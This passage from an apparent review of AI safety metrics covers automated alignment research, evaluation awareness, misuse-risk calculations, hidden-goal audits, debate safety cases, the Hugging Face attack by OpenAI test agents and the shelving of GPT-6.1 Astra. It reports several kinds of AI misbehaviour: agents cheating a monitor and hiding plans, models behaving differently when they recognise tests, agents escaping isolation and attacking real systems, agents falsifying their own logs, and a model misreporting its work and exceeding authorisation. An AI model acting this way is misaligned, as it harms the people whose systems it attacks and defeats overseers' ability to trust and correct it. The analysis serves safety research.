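The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from whether the large model agrees with it, and trains on the corrected labels. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within noise. The report doesn't include a test like this for the method that scored 0.97.

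Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit what the model knew. The method depends on how strongly the large model prefers one answer to the other before any training, and these preferences were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. The researchers had only asked the model to name answer A or B immediately, and letting it reason first might have produced a stronger preference. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. The method that scored 0.78 on small models gave no measurable benefit on the system the research is meant to help, though one failed attempt doesn't show that it cannot work on a large model.

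### Ten failures and several tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested its methods in more ways. Teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

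For each behaviour, the agents optimised for three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these shares as the method's score. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is 0, so a method has to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

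The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. On another benchmark, which the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations of up to five turns with Petri, the automated auditor, the trained models behaved better for almost every behaviour and conversation length. Petri is the cleanest of these tests, because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit.

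Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places in the agents' ranking. Petri rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is better.

| Place in the agents' ranking | Deception | Following planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle greatly improved the audit result, but moving the rest of the way to the top changed it very little. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so would a limit on how well small models can behave. Chen and colleagues say that four methods for each behaviour are too few to tell which explanation is right.

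The agents also outscored 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In some, it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers excluded these attempts, though the monitor may have missed others. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

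In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap in audit scores, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is not equivalent to the failed production test in April, when researchers tried a method that agents had found on small models. Here the agent worked directly on the production model and optimised its Petri audit score, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent test.

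### When the model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model recognises. The rate of bad behaviour that researchers observe is then

observed rate = *r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it does not)

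Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 60% of tests, the measured rate is 4.6%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%. The later version still misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use, even though it looks more than twice as safe in testing.

Models can often recognise tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Berglund and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models, when asked, could sort transcripts into tests and real use far better than chance. Models also sometimes mention unprompted that they are being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), reports such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. The true share of recognised tests may be higher,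 since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

A model's ability to recognise tests is hard to measure precisely. Researchers usually show the model transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and ask which is which. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) examined this method and found that the choice of model used to produce the ordinary transcripts accounted for about 11% of the variation in the results and could change which models ranked as most aware. A question that worked well for one model could produce near-chance answers from another, so a low score may reflect a poorly suited question rather than low awareness.

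It is less settled whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited a model's written reasoning and found that adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) did something similar with open models and found at most small effects on the answers.

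Editing a model's written reasoning may miss cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. With interpretability tools, researchers can look for a pattern in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They can then use the pattern to detect recognition, or steer the activations to strengthen or suppress it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by steering them in this way, but that the size and even the direction of the change varied between models.

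A change in behaviour after steering is also ambiguous. The model may have behaved well before steering only because it recognised the test, or the steering may have damaged something else, as it did when O'Brien and colleagues strengthened features linked to refusal. Steering by the same amount in an unrelated direction would help distinguish these explanations.

Test awareness is the biggest problem for measurements of what a model chooses to do, such as audits before release and tests for sabotage or sandbagging. It can also lower attack success rates, because a model may refuse a request that looks like a red-teaming exercise but grant one that seems to come from a real customer, though a successful attack still shows that the safeguard can fail. Judge accuracy is less affected when researchers tell the AI system which side to argue, but not when they want to learn whether it would lie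 without being told to. Reconstruction loss is probably the least affected, since researchers can calculate it on ordinary text that doesn't look like a test.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Held-out tasks are the protection against over-optimisation with the best evidence. Chen and colleagues repeated their search with three teams, each targeting a different jailbreak benchmark. All three appeared to succeed on their own benchmarks, where the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. On three benchmarks that each team had not seen, the average change for the winning method was close to zero.

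In a similar experiment on planted instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark. It widened the gap by 12% on a second benchmark, closed 2% of it on a third, and closed 69% on a fourth, which involved agents using tools. Testing on only one held-out benchmark could therefore have made the gains seem to transfer better or worse than they did overall.

The held-out tasks need to come from a different source. Wen and colleagues held out harder mathematics and programming problems, but some of the agents' shortcuts worked on those too. They now recommend searching on several datasets and then testing on entirely new ones. Testing whether a method transfers to a larger or production model can also expose a weakness that tests on small models miss, as the 0.5-point result shows. Successful transfer is harder to interpret, because a method that transfers to a model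 4.7 times as large may still fail on a leading one.

A limit on refusals also helps. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues' agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour together, a partly different list that included self-harm and harassment. The highest-scoring attempt got 48 on a combined scale, but the researchers rejected it. The best attempt that passed every check, including a limit on refusing harmless requests, got 22. Most rejected attempts failed the refusal check.

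Researchers can report scores adjusted for capability. Wang and colleagues ranked the models on each measure, predicted each safety ranking from the capability ranking, and correlated the parts that capability didn't predict. AgentHarm then had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, so the two shared something beyond the measured capability, probably a tendency to refuse harmful requests. None of the three benchmarks that most models completed had a detectable link to success on ordinary tasks after the adjustment. But the capability measure was based on two knowledge tests, which may miss the skills an agent needs, and the researchers ran each model only once. Adjusted scores are a useful addition to raw ones, but they should come with the list of models, since a different list can change the result.

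There is much less evidence for any safeguard against test awareness. Li and colleagues' benchmark lets developers check how recognisable a test is before they rely on it. Chen and colleagues rejected trained models that showed more signs of recognising the audit than the untrained ones did. However, their two large open models had shown almost no such signs to begin with, and the check could only detect signs that appeared in the text. Suppressing recognition through a model's activations could work even when the model doesn't express that recognition, but this method has not yet produced consistent results.

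## From a score to an estimate of catastrophic risk

No score described so far is an estimate of risk. An attack success rate measures how often attacks on a model succeed, but not how many people will attack it or how much damage they could do with its answers. To estimate risk, a developer has to combine the score with quantities that safety researchers have barely measured, and the result may depend more on those quantities than on the score.

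### The misuse chain

The extra harm that people do with a model's help in an average year is roughly

expected extra harm = *N* × *q* × *u* × *D*

*N* is the number of serious attempts in a year, and *q* is the share of attackers who defeat the safeguard before they run out of time, money or patience. *u* is how much the model's help then raises an attacker's chance of success, and *D* is the harm one success would do.

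Suppose that 50 people a year try to make a weapon, that a model's full help raises each person's chance of success by one in 1,000, and that a success would kill 10,000 people. Without safeguards, the model would add one successful attack every 20 years on average, or 500 expected deaths a year. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which shows how different safeguards would change the number of expected deaths if repeated attempts are independent.

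| Safeguard | Attackers who get through, per cent | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% success per attempt, 400 free attempts | 100 | 500 |
| 1% success per attempt, 400 free attempts | 98.2 | 491 |
| 10% success per attempt, ban after 10 attempts | 65.1 | 326 |
| 1% success per attempt, ban after 10 attempts | 9.6 | 48 |
| 5 hours' work, which 90% of attackers would do | 90 | 450 |
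| 100 hours' work, which 10% of attackers would do | 10 | 50 |

Cutting the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1% prevents only nine of the 500 expected deaths if attackers have 400 free attempts. To halve the risk, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.17%. If the developer bans accounts after ten attempts, the same cut from 10% to 1% prevents 85% of the deaths.

Raising the work needed to jailbreak a model from 5 hours to 100 also helps a great deal, but only if few attackers would spend 100 hours. It would barely slow someone who has set aside six months. It also stops helping once somebody posts a working jailbreak online.

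Because the factors are multiplied, an error in any of them changes the estimate by the same proportion. If the true number of attempts were 5 or 500 instead of 50, the 48 expected deaths would become about 5 or 480. Red teams only provide evidence about the share of attackers who get through, but a tenfold error in the number of attempts matters as much as one in that share.

### Benchmarks as one link in the chain

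Yu and colleagues did a similar calculation with published figures, but for money instead of deaths. They estimated what a medium-sized platform might pay in a year if GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material for users who try to get around its safeguards. In a benchmark, the model failed on 0.6% of such requests. They assumed that about 1% of queries are of this kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, that the platform handles 3.6 million queries a year and that damages average $31,591. Multiplying the five figures gives about $13,600 a year.

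The benchmark supplied only the 0.6% rate. Halving that rate would halve the cost, but replacing the average damages with the researchers' high estimate of $2.9 million would multiply the cost by 92. Copyright risk is also unusually easy to estimate, because courts keep records of lawsuits and damages, whereas no such records exist for pandemics started with a chatbot's help.

Few benchmarks provide much else that a developer could use in such a calculation. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those had a principled basis for the divisions. About two thirds tested single exchanges, whereas somebody trying to make a weapon would probably consult a model for weeks.

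The benchmarks also cover risks unevenly. The researchers counted 170 (81%) that tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that people already anticipate, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. A narrow benchmark can still measure what it was designed to measure, but it is misleading for a developer to present a high score on it as evidence of safety in general. Only 34% of the benchmarks came with a statement of which risks they left out.

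Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. After weighting, its expected failures are about 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful requests, so a gap of less than three percentage points in the refusal rate becomes a sixfold difference in expected failures. This weighting is sensible for everyday harms but could mislead for mass harm, because requests for help with a nerve agent are extremely rare and would get almost no weight unless the calculation also included severity.

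### A trial of whether the help is enough

Models score very well on biology exams, which suggests that *u*, the extra chance of success, could be large. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

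The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

With only nine successes in total, the result is compatible with AI reducing the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6, so it doesn't show that the AI was useless. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

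Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of the group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*p* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

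To apply this to the chain, suppose a novice has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds 0.4 in 1,000, and by 2.62 adds about 1.6 in 1,000. With the invented figures of 50 attempts and 10,000 deaths, a model without safeguards would add 200 expected deaths a year at the first ratio and 810 at the second. At the bottom of the interval, it would prevent some deaths. This calculation goes beyond the trial's result, because the trial did not test whether the ratio for one task holds for a whole project.

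Participants' records help explain why the models' high exam scores did not lead to more success in the laboratory. Models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, which a novice may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

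The trial's main limitation is its age. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether novices could set one up or obtain the materials. The result is good evidence that exam scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices, but weak evidence about trained biologists or models from late 2026.

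### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* how a developer could combine these links into an argument that misuse risk stays below a chosen threshold. Time is the central quantity in their argument because they assume that an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes.

Experts first estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year and how long each would be willing to persist. They also estimate the chance of success after a given amount of work, both without AI and with an unguarded model. A red team then tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long each one takes. The developer adds extra time for account bans, which a separate team measures. The risk in each situation is

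risk = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how attackers vary in the time they would spend. The developer calculates this once for the guarded model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

Researchers can estimate risk from the expert hours that red teams report. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model reaches a 2% chance of success after 60 days. If safeguards make her spend another 40 days looking for jailbreaks, she reaches the same 2% after 100 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 60 days but only a tenth for 100, the share who reach a 2% chance falls from 50% to 10%.

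The argument also relies on what the developer does after release. The red team keeps attacking, and if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. It would be too slow against an attack that takes a few days, which they leave as an open problem. Their case covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to a government or a well-funded group.

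Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation, "some of which are false". For example, they assume that the number of attempts each year is fixed, and that attackers ask a guarded model the same questions in the same order as they would ask an unguarded one. They argue that a developer can make all six conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. But they rely on expert judgement as evidence that the assumptions are conservative, and also for the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the damage. The red team's hours are among the few inputs that come from an experiment.

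### What a clean audit is worth

A similar calculation applies to audits for hidden goals. Suppose that 10% of models like the one under audit have a hidden goal, and that the audit detects 75% of such goals and raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. These figures are also invented, although 75% matches the share of human teams, three out of four, that found the hidden goal in Anthropic's best-known auditing game.

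Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden goal. The audit catches 75 of them and misses 25. Of the 900 clean models, it wrongly flags 45 and passes 855. In total it passes 880 models, 25 of which have a hidden goal, so the chance that a model with a clean result has one is 25/880, or about 2.8%. In general,

chance of a hidden goal after a clean result = *b*(1 − TPR) / (*b*(1 − TPR) + (1 − *b*)(1 − FPR))

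where *b* is again the share of models with a hidden goal, and TPR and FPR are the detection and false alarm rates.

The 75% detection rate comes from planted goals, and goals that arise naturally may be harder to find. If the audit detects only 20% of natural goals, it misses 80 of the 100 and passes 935 models in total. A clean result then lowers the developer's estimate only from 10% to 80/935, or about 8.6%. A large drop in the detection rate is plausible, since the average solve rate in AuditBench fell by more than half between the easiest and hardest models.

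Repeating the audit helps only if the audits fail for different reasons. If each audit detects a hidden goal 75% of the time, three independent clean results would reduce the chance of a hidden goal to 0.2%. If all three audits have the same blind spot, such as a goal that the model never mentions in conversation, the chance would stay at around 3%.

The starting figure of 10% matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. With 75% detection, a developer who starts from 1% ends up at about 0.3% after a clean result, and one who starts from 50% at about 21%. Two people can therefore agree on everything about an audit and still disagree about whether to release the model. These percentages also cover only the chance that the model has a hidden goal, not the chance that it has a harmful one it can act on.

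### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI system that may be slightly more capable than its overseers. In its scenario, an AI company uses an agent to do AI research, including safety research, and worries that the agent might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

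Their argument has four main claims:

- debate training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can;
- an agent that plays that well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases;
- further training while the agent is in use keeps the error rate below a fixed limit;
- errors up to that limit cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim is harder to support than it sounds. If the error limit is 1% and the agent gives 2,000 answers, 20 may be wrong. The developer can't tell which errors the judges would miss, so Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as possible. The developer would then have to show that 20 deliberately hostile answers could not cause a disaster, and whether they could depends on computer security rather than on debate.

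The judge accuracies from debate experiments support the second claim only in part. They are evidence that people reward correct answers when they judge a debate, but they don't show whether training has reached the best play. Training could fall short if a model engages in *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, the model might never use a particular counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to rule this out with confidence.

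In principle, people could find the truth by examining every argument, counterargument and reply, but that would take far too long. Debate is meant to reach the same verdict by following a single line of argument. This works only if small errors in the debaters' probabilities do not change the verdict, a condition that Buhl and colleagues call stability. Another gap is that they offer no evidence for stability yet. In the form of debate they prefer, an unstable question gets no answer, so a lack of stability would make the system less useful but not necessarily unsafe.

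The table lists premises of the two safety cases that no current metric supports.

| Premise | Safety case | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| The test requests represent what attackers would ask for | Misuse | Expert judgement |
| Experts have not underestimated the number of attempts, the attackers' patience or the damage | Misuse | Expert judgement |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Misuse | Arguments about the goals and abilities of 2025 models |
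| The model has not avoided winning strategies on purpose | Debate | Ideas for future research |
| Small errors in probability do not change the verdict | Debate | None |
| People make few systematic errors when they judge questions that nobody can check | Debate | Trial debates on questions with known answers |

Clymer and colleagues defend the third premise partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That claim was about the models of 2025, and a developer would have to defend it again for each new model, especially now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

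Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can support a strong argument with current techniques, and they present it mainly as a way to find out which evidence is missing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases take their name from industries with long experience of safety cases, but adopt too little of those industries' practice of identifying and reducing hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to Clymer and colleagues' misuse case, which requires testing for as long as the model is in use, than to the debate sketch, which mostly concerns how training should work rather than what could go wrong in use.

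### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Events in 2026 allow a rough check on whether safety scores predict real trouble. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on difficult tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

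The agents attacked real systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they gained access to Hugging Face's servers, credentials and a limited amount of private data, and later took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. No one had told them to do any of this. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and a few refused to take part.

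Published scores could hardly have given a specific warning of the attack. System cards cover released models, whereas the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release. The test the agents were taking measured whether they could break into software, not whether they would attack a company without being told to. The attack did not improve their scores, so someone who looked only at those scores would not have known about it. Many agents already had the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found them, and they hoped to learn more about the grader from Hugging Face's systems.

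OpenAI did have unpublished evidence. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during the run. Those two rates might have been the most useful safety metrics of the year if OpenAI had calculated them before the attack.

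OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during such tasks. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A score measured under those conditions would have been accurate for customers but would have badly understated the rate in the internal tests, where most of those protections were missing. Developers therefore need to report the conditions a safety score applies to, and some of the riskiest conditions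 may be inside their own laboratories.

The incident also exposed a weakness in audits that look for sabotage by reading transcripts, because agents can falsify them. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. All the falsifications METR found were small trials aimed at an automatic grader rather than at people, but the investigators concede they may have missed more sophisticated cases.

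METR's report is independent but limited. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR wants for fuller inquiries, including permission to search training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. Such searches would begin to provide a rate of near misses, which safety cases currently lack.

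One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot in a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This is one person's reaction, but it suggests that even specialists who follow the published evidence closely had not expected the attack.

### A test result that stopped a release

In September 2026, internal test results led OpenAI to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without asking them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

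Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. These gains may be connected to the failures, since an agent that keeps going despite obstacles is also more likely to exceed a limit. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had to balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A developer that measured only task completion would have seen an improvement.

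Outside testers had found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model carried out an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra did this even after an explicit instruction to leave other targets alone.

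These percentages do not estimate how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and the model may sometimes have realised that the exercise was a simulation. The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, but one that believes no real company is at risk might behave worse. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is still worth taking seriously, because a better ability to recognise simulations is only one possible explanation and the others are more alarming.

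The shelved release shows that a score can influence a decision without a full chain of probabilities linking it to catastrophe. OpenAI could decide not to sell an agent that exceeds its authority without knowing how many deaths such an agent might cause. However, the news reports give neither the scores nor the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently.

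Monitoring also seems to have improved after July. Mint reports that on 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In the earlier case, almost two months passed between the first signs in late May and the start of a full response. The two incidents differ greatly in scale, but the time from first misbehaviour to shutdown is a directly relevant safety metric that developers can measure in real use.

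### The best evidence or the easiest

A developer could use an explicit model of risk instead of these metrics. Clymer and colleagues believe that even an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, because people who release an AI system without one are still guessing about risk, only less openly. An explicit calculation lets critics challenge each number and see which one matters most, such as the attackers' patience in the table of invented safeguards.

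Comparing two risks takes less information than estimating either one in absolute terms. If a developer is choosing between two safeguards for the same model, the number of attempts, the value of the model's help and the damage are about the same for both. These factors cancel out, so the ratio of the two risks is the ratio of the shares of attackers who get through. A red team can estimate that ratio if its members resemble real attackers in skill and persistence. Deciding whether to release the model at all requires an absolute estimate, so the developer needs every number in the chain.

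Critics answer that researchers measure what is easy to measure, and that the worst outcomes are likely to come from risks they don't measure. The review by Yu and colleagues found 170 benchmarks for predetermined risks and two for unforeseen ones, which supports the critics, as does the Hugging Face attack. Very few benchmarks test what large groups of agents do together, and none of the measures used for debate, jailbreaks or autoencoders would have detected agents leaving messages for one another. Good scores may also draw attention and money away from dangers that have no score.

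The critics' case is strongest against reassuring results. A failed test may be reason enough to hold a model back, but a developer who relies on a pass still has to show that the test covered the right dangers, that the model did not behave differently because it was being tested, and that conditions in use will be similar to those in the test. Metrics are therefore better evidence for delaying a release than for going ahead with it, although developers publish most of them alongside releases.

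Yu and colleagues propose that AI developers use a safety factor, as engineers do. A bridge designer who expects a load of 10 tonnes may build for 30 to allow for whatever the calculation left out. Developers could similarly treat a benchmark's failure rate as the lowest plausible rate in real use and multiply it by a margin. Engineers can base their margins on decades of structural failures, but AI developers have only a few public incidents to draw on. One model's tendency to compromise computer systems changed by a factor of 100 between set-ups, so a margin of three would have been far too small for it.
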